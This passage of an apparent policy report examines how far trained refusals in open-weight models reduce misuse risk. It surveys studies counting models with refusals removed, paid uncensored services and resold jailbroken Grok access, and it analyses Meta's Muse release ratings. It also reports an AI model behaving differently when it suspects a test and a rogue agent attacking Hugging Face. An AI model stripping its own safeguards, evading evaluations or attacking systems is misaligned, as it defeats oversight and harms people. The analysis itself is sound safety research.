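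Safeguards added after training have done much worse. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested six defences against malicious retraining on four open models, and in all 72 runs the model ended up more harmful than at release. They conclude that such defences can delay an attacker but that developers should not yet treat them as durable. Many earlier tests stopped after a fixed amount of retraining, but an attacker who has the weights can continue.

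Filtering is the most durable safeguard so far, but it remains unproven on the larger models where developers would most need it. The largest model in these filtering experiments has 6.9 billion weights, about a seventeenth as many as gpt-oss, and most of the studies used medicine or other harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge. Thinking Machines still calls filtering an active research question, partly because a capable model might deduce what its developer removed. A developer that wanted credit for filtering a much larger model would have to test for this itself before publishing the weights.

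## Evidence on who uses open models with refusals removed

Anyone who gives an open model's refusals partial credit as a risk mitigation assumes that a good share of would-be misusers give up when a model refuses, but no published study seems to have measured that share. Researchers have instead counted altered copies on public sites, while journalists and security firms have described businesses that sell access to models without refusals. Such models have clearly become easy to get, but it is much harder to work out how many people get them in order to cause harm.

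### Thousands of altered copies

Casper and colleagues refer to "thousands" of open text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) says only that such models are "numerous". Three studies of Hugging Face give more exact figures.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, found 11,598 text models without proper safeguards. They could not test every model, so they started with about 1,200 known examples and traced which models and training datasets derived from which others, since a model built from an altered one usually lacks refusals too. They checked a random sample of 84 models, and all 84 lacked proper safeguards. The number of new models without these safeguards rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025.

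This count overstates how many distinct models had their refusals removed. About three-quarters of the models were compressed versions of others, and Lin and colleagues also included models that had never been trained to refuse. Including those models greatly affects the download figures. The average of 15,461 downloads per model implies a total of about 180 million, but the ten most popular models account for nearly half of that, and seven of those ten are developers' original releases. People who downloaded those seven were not necessarily looking for a model without refusals.

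*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) searched Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored" in the names, tags and descriptions of models, and had found 8,608 repositories, the pages that hold a model's files, by 9 September 2025. These had 43.1 million recorded downloads, not counting about a tenth of the repositories, for which download figures were missing. The search terms included "roleplay", so the repository count may include some models that people adapted for fiction without trying to remove refusals.

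Sokhansanj also tested 20 of the altered models on 50 unsafe requests. These models complied with 80% of the requests on average, compared with 19% for a few unaltered models. The label "uncensored" is therefore mostly accurate, although some altered models still refuse some requests.

The most recent of the three studies, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), covers January 2024 to early March 2026. It separates altered models from copies of them that other people repackaged, usually compressed to run on ordinary computers. An AI classifier sorted the search results, and 10a Labs did not check the classifier's accuracy against human judgement.

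| Study | Period | Models found | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | To March 2025 | 11,598, including compressed copies and models that never refused | About 180 million, nearly half of them for ten models |
| Sokhansanj | To September 2025 | 8,608 repositories | 43.1 million |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 altered models and 8,164 repackaged copies | Not reported |

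Excluding compressed versions lowers Lin and colleagues' total to about 3,000, close to the 3,471 that 10a Labs found, though the two studies cover different periods and define the models differently.

The number of open models with refusals removed has kept growing. According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 newly altered models a month until November 2025, when a tool that automates the work became available, and about 338 a month after that. Michigan Public reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that by July, more than 6,500 models on the site were tagged as having had their safeguards removed. Hugging Face removed one that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks, but many others remained.

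Removing a model from one page often has little effect. Hugging Face no longer hosts an account that had published 936 repackaged copies, but 10a Labs found that versions of them are still available elsewhere. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models they studied were also on other hosting sites.

### How altered copies compare with originals

Altered copies account for a small share of open-model downloads. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads across thousands of repositories, only slightly more than the 38.4 million for a single original model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. *The ATOM Report* (2026) puts downloads of about 1,500 leading open models at over 3 billion between November 2023 and March 2026. Sokhansanj's total is about 1.4% of that, but the comparison is rough because the two counts cover different periods and selections of models.

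The number of altered models can also rise without more people wanting them. When a tool makes altering a model almost effortless, one enthusiast can publish dozens that hardly anyone downloads. Applications built on these models are a better sign of use, and 10a Labs found 1,643 such applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code. About 30 new ones appeared each month in mid-2024, rising to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025.

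That growth began months before the automated tool came out. It coincided with improvements in software that installs a model with a single command, and 10a Labs concludes that use depends more on how easily people can install these models than on how many exist. This gives some support to partial credit, because it suggests that the small inconvenience of finding and installing an altered copy deters some people. But that inconvenience has shrunk, and the people in question were programmers choosing a component, few of whom can have been as motivated as someone planning a serious crime.

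### Paying for a model without refusals

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards. However, users who lack the skill can rely on other people who have it.

An unskilled person could get a copy of an open model with its refusals already removed, but still needed a computer that could run it. Leading open models are too large for most home computers. In the 10a Labs data, 41% of the entries were models with 3 to 8 billion weights, a size that suits laptops and consumer graphics chips. The models such a person could use were therefore usually not among the best.

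Hosted services remove this limit. They were still rare in October 2025, when Sokhansanj found only one model altered to remove refusals among the 529 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. By early 2026, 10a Labs had described a commercial service that sold access to several such models alongside mainstream ones. The service's operator had paid an independent developer to make one of them, and charged 20 cents per million input tokens for another.

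At the end of August 2026, a Palo Alto start-up launched a version of GLM-5.3 without many of its usual safeguards (Wright, 2026, *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*). Z.ai had released the original that same month. The staged release that Tse and colleagues praised gave Z.ai time to test the model, but within weeks of its release anyone could pay to avoid its refusals.

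Customers can use Abliteration's service through a web browser or connect their own software to it, according to SC Media's *abliteration ai launches service for uncensored ai models*. The company's co-founder says the service helps defenders, who need to reproduce what attackers do, while critics warn of misuse. The company introduced a cheaper version in October (Wright, 2026, *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its 'Unrestricted AI'*).

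Using such a service takes about as much skill as using ChatGPT. This weakens the argument that a small group with little technical ability would never get past a large model's refusals. In the earlier illustration of expected harm, refusals would prevent a smaller share of the harm from determined actors with little skill, perhaps within weeks of the model's release.

Hosted services leave some barriers to misuse in place. Someone with a passing impulse may never look for such a service, and a biological attack still takes laboratory work. A commentary in The Strategist, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, therefore goes too far in arguing that these services remove "the last meaningful barrier" between malicious actors and powerful AI tools.

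Such services may be easier to trace than private copies, but The Strategist notes that some advertise that they keep no logs of requests and that they accept cryptocurrency.

### What offenders have used

The clearest evidence of misuse concerns images. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated sexual abuse imagery of children, which shows that people with a strong enough motive will use altered models on a large scale. But image models are usually much smaller than leading text models and easier to alter and run at home. The same offenders might have found a large text model harder to adapt, at least before hosted services appeared.

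Altered text models also reach people who never download one. Lin and colleagues identified 52 web applications that ran on open models without safeguards, and 37 of these applications offered sexual role-play. One application had more than 14,000 active users, and its operator ran it on renamed copies of open models altered to remove refusals. Some users wrote role-play scenarios involving child abuse, and when the operator began removing the scenarios, they tried to get around its rules.

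The evidence on cybercrime is mixed. Lin and colleagues searched 16,106 listings on three underground forums and found 32 that involved models without safeguards. About 60% of these promoted applications, including some that sellers claimed were built on GPT-J-6B, an early open model that had no refusals to remove. The other listings included advice from experienced users on setting up a private alternative to paid criminal chatbots. The number of listings is small, but the researchers searched for the names of known models, so they would have missed any seller who hid the model's name.

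Other criminals use hosted models from major companies. *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (Todd, August 2026) reported that a chatbot marketed to cybercriminals was reselling access to Grok, xAI's hosted model, with its safeguards bypassed. In September, the security company Sophos found another service on a hacking forum that could generate malware. Its seller offered it as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT and Claude (Markovic, 2026, *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*). Criminals seem to treat jailbroken hosted models and models without refusals as substitutes, and presumably choose whichever is cheaper or more reliable.

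In a rare example from Michigan Public, a user of a cybercrime forum who wanted to make scam calls with AI asked how to get around a model's safeguards, and another user recommended a tool for removing them. This is only one exchange, and nobody knows whether the first user took the advice. But it shows how someone without the skill to remove refusals can learn of a tool for doing so from a stranger.

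The evidence on extremist use is even weaker. Michigan Public also cites a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. "Uncensored" could mean an altered copy of a model or a hosted service, and the claim may be false.

Offenders don't need a copy with refusals removed if the original model already complies with their requests. GLM-5.2, for example, refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking tasks. Some lawful users choose it for the same reason. After an AI agent built with OpenAI's technology attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse data from the incident. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) describes fears that restrictions on cybersecurity work in American models will drive customers to Chinese ones.

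None of these cases is a catastrophe of the kind that safety frameworks cover. Özcan and colleagues note that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but warn against taking this as evidence of safety. They are right to be cautious, since open models may not have been capable enough to enable such misuse. In OpenAI's worst-case tests in 2025, for instance, gpt-oss stayed below the company's "High" level even without refusals. If a model cannot help much with a biological weapon, the absence of attacks is almost no evidence of whether its refusals deterred anyone.

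Recorded cases also give a distorted picture of which models offenders prefer. Hosting companies can publish the abuse they find in their logs, but someone running an altered copy at home appears in the record only if they talk about it or the police seize their computer. Finding more cases that involve hosted models would therefore not show that offenders use altered copies less.

### Why downloads do not measure deterrence

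Download counts do not show how many people use a model. Hugging Face does not publish how many different people download a model, and Sokhansanj points out that the same person may download it again for each new computer or temporary cloud machine. But one download can also serve thousands of people through a web application, and Hugging Face's total does not include downloads from other sites.

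Most people who use altered models probably have lawful aims. Altered models are popular for fiction, adult role-play and security research, and some people dislike a company deciding what a model may discuss. Lin and colleagues found 229 applications on GitHub and judged most to be benign and 14 (about 6%) to be malicious. The 10a Labs study classed 25% of its applications as malicious, but it classed all the rest as "ambiguous", on the grounds that their makers had deliberately chosen a model without safeguards. Nobody checked its classifier's results, whereas two security professionals reviewed the applications for Lin and colleagues. Neither study surveyed the people who used the applications.

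Even perfect data on who uses altered copies, and why, would leave out the people whom refusals stopped, such as someone who asks a dangerous question, gets a refusal and drops the idea.

A developer could not use the download figures to decide whether refusals deserve full credit as a risk mitigation or none. Suppose a million people each download one open model, 14,000 of them (1.4%) choose an altered copy, and 500 of the million want help with a serious crime. Refusals have stopped none of the 500 if they all chose altered copies, but have stopped all of them if they each downloaded an original model and gave up when it refused. The download figures would be the same in both cases.

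Nearly 99% of downloads are of unaltered models, but this doesn't show that refusals work, because most of those users never wanted anything the model would refuse. The thousands of altered copies don't show that refusals are useless either, since most of the people who download them may not be dangerous.

### How researchers could measure it

Researchers could measure deterrence directly by giving people a reason to get past a refusal and recording how many did. The task would have to be harmless, and the answers would have to be unavailable elsewhere. For example, researchers could teach an open model facts about an invented subject, then train one version to refuse questions about it and leave another that answers them. They would also post a copy of the first version with the refusals removed, where participants could find it with some effort.

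The researchers would randomly assign participants to a version of the model with or without refusals and pay them for correct answers. If 80 of 100 people succeed without refusals and 20 of 100 succeed with them, the refusals have prevented three-quarters of the successes. A third group could get the version with refusals and be told that a hosted service offers the same model without them. If 72 of 100 people in this group succeed, the refusals have prevented only 10% of the successes. The researchers could also vary the payment to measure how quickly the effect fades as people become more motivated.

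The results would apply best to casual misuse and perhaps to fraud, where money is the motive. Payment within ethical limits could not make volunteers as determined as someone who wants to kill many people, and volunteers may behave differently when they know that researchers are watching. Still, the experiment would measure how many ordinary users look for an altered copy, instead of leaving that to guesswork.

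Companies that host models could add evidence from their usage logs, which show whether people rephrase a request after a refusal, change the subject or leave, but not whether those who leave go to another service. Researchers could study where people go next by recruiting volunteers to share their browsing history. This might work for common kinds of misuse, but people planning mass-casualty attacks are so rare, and so unlikely to volunteer, that even a very large panel would probably include none.

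## How Meta rated and released its Muse models in 2026

When Meta released its Muse models in 2026, it had to judge how far its safeguards reduced their risk without a known figure for how many people refusals deter. It hosted the first models on its own servers and rated their chemical and biological risk "high" before safeguards. In October it published the weights of a later version, Muse Spark Open. Meta didn't state in its announcement how dangerous that model would be without refusals.

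| Model | Release in 2026 | Chemical and biological risk | Cybersecurity risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April, hosted | "High" before safeguards, "moderate or lower" after | "Moderate or lower" |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July, hosted | "High" before, "moderate or lower" after | "High" not ruled out before, "moderate or lower" after |
| Muse Glimmer | August, open weights | "Moderate or lower" | "Moderate or lower", inferred from Muse Spark |
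| Muse Spark Open | October, open weights | Not given in the announcement | Not given in the announcement |

### Muse Spark on Meta's servers

Meta's assistant, Meta AI, runs on Muse Spark. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, Meta writes that it could not rule out that releasing the model publicly without safeguards would materially contribute to its chemical and biological threat scenarios. It therefore rated the model "high", added safeguards, and lowered the rating to "moderate or lower". Meta did not need to lower its cybersecurity rating, mainly because Muse Spark was far from able to automate the attacks in the company's scenarios.

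Meta attributes the lower chemical and biological rating to a combination of safeguards: refusing dangerous topics, detecting and deterring people who keep trying, and monitoring users' behaviour over long periods. Only the refusals can be part of the weights. Meta does not say in its summary of the ratings how much each safeguard contributed, so readers can't tell whether refusals alone would have been enough for the lower rating.

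Muse Spark refused 98% of requests on BioTIER, and Meta's framework gives 80% as an example of a pass mark for that test. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95.4%, GPT-5.4 75.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 59.2%. On a second refusal test, about chemical agents, Muse Spark scored 99.4%. Meta ran both tests on the deployed system, including any filters around the model, so the weights alone might have scored lower.

Other results in the same report suggest that the model needed those outer layers. An automated attacker that adapted its approach over several turns got Muse Spark to produce prohibited content 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. That test covers harmful content in general, so it does not show how the model would respond to an attacker seeking help with a biological weapon. Human testers from outside Meta also found a handful of working jailbreaks, most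 of which Meta fixed in its assistant before launch.

Apollo Research, a safety organisation that also tested the model, found that Muse Spark recognised evaluations as tests more often than any other model Apollo had observed. This could make refusal scores misleading if the model behaves better when it suspects a test. Meta found evidence of changed behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or affected the launch decision. These findings are a reason to be careful with the scores, but they don't show that the refusals were weaker than reported.

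In May, Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, said that Muse Spark was "not suitable for open sourcing". This is consistent with the ratings, because Meta had judged the model acceptable with safeguards that depended partly on its own servers, and publishing the weights would have removed most of them. But that may not have been his reason, since a company may also want to keep its best model from competitors.

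In early June, Meta added a mode in which several copies of Muse Spark work on a problem together. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, the mode did not change the risk ratings.

### A more capable model with stronger refusals

Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 in July and offered it to outside developers, who could connect it to their own tools and give it their own instructions. Risk changed most in cybersecurity. The model solved 92.9% of the hacking exercises in Cybench at the first attempt, up from 65.4% for the original. Meta could no longer rule out a "high" cybersecurity rating before safeguards, and it kept the "high" rating for chemical and biological risk.

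With safeguards, both ratings fell to "moderate or lower". Meta writes that it adapted the safeguards to its developer service and that they again included measures to deter persistent misuse and look for patterns in users' activity over time. The lower ratings therefore apply to a hosted model. Meta based its assessment on the developer service because it gave users more freedom than Meta's other products, but someone who has the weights has far more freedom than any customer of that service.

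The July report does separate the model from its surroundings more clearly than the April one. Meta tested up to three versions:

- the model without the filters and other guardrails on Meta's servers
- the complete system that customers use
- a "helpful-only" model that never had refusal training

Meta reports a BioTIER score of 97.7% under the name it uses for the first version. If Meta used that name consistently, the trained refusals alone did almost as well as the complete April system. The refusals also became much harder to get around, with attackers' success rate on one jailbreak test falling from 25.2% for the original Muse Spark to 0.5% for version 1.1. These results would support giving the refusals substantial credit as a mitigation against people who only send requests, but they don't show whether the refusals would still work after someone retrains the model.

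Meta confusingly calls the first version "unmitigated", even though only the third, helpful-only version lacks refusal training. The first version's refusals could have hidden some of the model's ability. Meta reduced this problem by leaving refused answers out of the scores and using the helpful-only version where refusals might interfere. Leaving out refusals prevents a dangerous model from scoring zero, but the score then depends on which questions it answered. The label probably made little difference to the outcome, since Meta could not rule out "high" in either area.

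Meta also withholds the full list of its chemical and biological safeguards, saying that publishing it would weaken them, so outsiders can't check how much of the reduction came from refusals. Secrecy is reasonable for a hosted model, where attackers have to guess which defences they face, but less so for open weights, which attackers can examine for as long as they like.

### A small open model and a promise of a larger one

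Meta did not need to count trained refusals as a risk mitigation to release Muse Glimmer, its first open model in the Muse series. Published in August, the model has about 30 billion weights and can run on a powerful home computer. Meta trained it as a much smaller model with some of Muse Spark's abilities. *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a copy of Meta's model card posted by Unsloth, which makes tools for open models, explains how Meta arrived at the ratings.

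Meta decided that Muse Glimmer was not a frontier model under its framework because it was generally less capable than Muse Spark. The framework's release rules therefore did not apply, but Meta assessed the model as a precaution. It tested chemical and biological risk directly. For cybersecurity, it inferred a rating of "moderate or lower" because the more capable Muse Spark had received that rating. It used the same reasoning for the risk of losing control of the model.

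The inference about cybersecurity doesn't account for fine-tuning. Meta rated Muse Spark for hosted use, but its framework calls for cyber tests to include fine-tuning when a frontier model's weights will be open. A weaker model that outsiders can retrain isn't necessarily safer than a stronger one that they can't. The danger was probably small here because Muse Spark was far from being able to carry out the attacks in Meta's scenarios, but the same inference would be much riskier for a model derived from version 1.1.

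For chemistry and biology, Meta compared Muse Glimmer with open models already available. Muse Glimmer did about as well as others of its size and worse than the larger Kimi K3, from a Chinese developer, on all six tests in the card. Meta concluded that the release was unlikely to make new threats possible. It also ran tests of the particular obstacles that stop real attackers, and the results supported the same rating. The card mentions safety training, but Meta's argument would hold even if Muse Glimmer refused nothing, provided that retraining could not make it much more dangerous. The card doesn't describe a test of whether retraining could do so.

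On the day it announced Muse Glimmer, Meta promised to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, and Mark Zuckerberg published an essay of more than 6,000 words, "The Future is for Everyone". According to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*, he argues that advanced AI should be spread widely instead of remaining controlled by a few companies or governments. He contrasts Meta's aim of a "personal superintelligence" for individuals with the approach of rivals that sell controlled access to their models.

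His emphasis had changed since the previous summer, when he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). The two positions are compatible, since a company can favour openness in general and still withhold particular models. But the case for spreading AI widely is about the benefits of release, which cannot replace safeguards for a "high" model under Meta's April framework.

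Critics have attacked Meta's strategy on several grounds. DeepLearning.AI's *Life After Llama* describes the closed release of Muse Spark as a turn away from the open-weight Llama models that many developers had relied on. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) presents the August announcements as a new attempt to rescue a struggling AI strategy. Fortune (2026) observes that Meta's commitment to open weights had become less clear over the previous year. If commercial pressure pushed Meta first towards closed models and then back towards open ones, outsiders have more reason to want to see the risk assessment behind each decision.

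### What Meta disclosed about Muse Spark Open

Meta published Muse Spark Open on 15 October, a little over nine weeks after promising it. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as version 1.2, a successor to the model Meta rated in July. It has 816 billion weights, about 27 times as many as Muse Glimmer. Meta designed it for programming and long tasks with little supervision.

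In the announcement, Meta writes that open weights raise considerations of their own and that the model "has additional safety post-training for that reason". Meta describes no other safety difference from the hosted version there. It reports "strong safeguards" in the risk categories it measured and says the model met its framework's thresholds for release. It directs readers to the model card for detailed results.

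The announcement doesn't show how much credit Meta gave the refusals for reducing risk. Meta gives no risk rating before or after safeguards, and doesn't say whether testers retrained the model or whether Meta removed hazardous knowledge from it. Meta also doesn't say whether the model would have met the thresholds without the "safety post-training." That term most naturally means better refusals, but it could include attempts to erase knowledge or make retraining harder.

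Meta added the training because the weights would be open, which suggests that it expected the training to offer some protection after release. It is reasonable to expect this for casual misuse, including by customers of the several companies that host Muse Spark Open on their own servers. However, Meta's wording does not establish that it counted the training as protection against someone planning a chemical or biological attack.

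The release also weakens the argument that such a person could not alter the model. Meta says that Muse Spark Open runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers, and it points developers to PyTorch-supported software for training the model further. Retraining a model of this size still takes much more computing power than running it. But Meta promises in its framework to consider adversaries who retrain an open model, and it would be odd to leave them out when assessing one that it encourages people to customise.

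Meta released the model's weights before publishing a full evaluation report, which it promised "soon". Its April framework calls for an updated report when a closed model becomes open, but is loose enough about timing to allow the report to follow the release. Unsloth already offers a compressed version of the model, *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, which illustrates how quickly copies leave a developer's control.

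European rules may not fill the gap. Kitson (2026) notes in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta has refused to sign the EU's code of practice, so it has not accepted the code's provision on fine-tuning attacks. Kitson adds that the AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose a systemic risk.

Meta did not open its strongest models. In September it released Muse Spark 1.3 but would not say whether it would publish the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). It also kept the more advanced Muse Wonder closed. According to Kitson, Wang explained that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. Kitson contrasts this with Zuckerberg's suggestion on a podcast that it could be dangerous if competitors keep their most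 powerful models secret.

Wang also gave a strategic reason for openness. He expects open models to dominate the industry and wants the United States to remain the centre of their development. He expects Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open and sees foreign adoption of its principles as good.

### What could have changed since May

Meta did not explain in its announcement how it got from Wang's statement in May to the release in October. Several explanations fit the public record, and more than one could be true.

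Meta may have decided that its models' refusals had become good enough. The refusals resisted jailbreaks much better in July than in April, and Meta trained Muse Spark Open further after that. If Meta rated the model "high" before safeguards and then lowered the rating because of tests that used only jailbreaks, it counted the refusals fully as a risk mitigation.

The extra training may instead have produced a safeguard that survives retraining. If so, Meta could count it as a mitigation even against determined actors. This would be a considerable advance, since all six defences that Zloczower and colleagues tested eventually failed. Meta could also have filtered dangerous material out of version 1.2's training data, but the announcement doesn't mention this.

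Another possibility is that Meta compared the model with open models already available, as it did for Muse Glimmer. Meta's figures make this plausible. The table combines scores from the April and July reports with those in the Muse Glimmer card. Differences of a few points may reflect changes in how Meta ran the tests.

| Test, % correct | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 | Kimi K3 (open) |
|---|---|---|---|
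| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 49.7 | 52.0 | 48.0 |
| Human pathogens (HPCT) | 55.7 | 61.9 | 59.6 |
| Molecular biology (MBCT) | 54.4 | 53.2 | 58.9 |
| Biology relevant to weapons (WMDP) | 88.4 | 89.0 | 89.1 |
| Chemistry relevant to weapons (WMDP) | 85.6 | 87.0 | 84.2 |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 87.3 | 88.0 | 81.9 |

By August, an open model did about as well as the hosted Muse models that Meta had rated "high". If Kimi K3 can give an attacker the same help, Muse Spark Open adds little risk and its refusals hardly matter. However, a similar comparison in April did not stop Meta from rating Muse Spark "high" before safeguards. Meta tested Muse Spark and three unnamed open models on the obstacles that attackers face. The best open model scored 53.3% on chemical threats, compared with 66.7% for Muse Spark, and 56.3% on biological threats, compared with 50% for Muse Spark. Both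 scored 92% on carrying out an operation. This explanation therefore works only if Meta gave the comparison more weight in October, or found that the open alternatives had improved enough to change its judgement.

Meta may also have changed its rules. It evaluated Muse Spark Open under its "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", which has a different name from the April framework. A new threshold could allow a release that the old one would have blocked, even for the same model with the same safeguards.

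Finally, Wang may have been talking only about the original Muse Spark, or about Meta's commercial position at the time. Muse Spark was Meta's newest model in May, but by October the company had Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder. Releasing the weights of version 1.2 therefore gave away less of an advantage. That could explain the timing, but the model would be just as useful to an attacker.

The rating before safeguards would help narrow these possibilities, provided testers had removed the model's refusals and retrained it for dangerous tasks. If that rating was still "moderate or lower", Meta did not need to credit refusals. If it was "high", readers would then need to know whether Meta repeated its refusal tests on the retrained model before lowering the rating.
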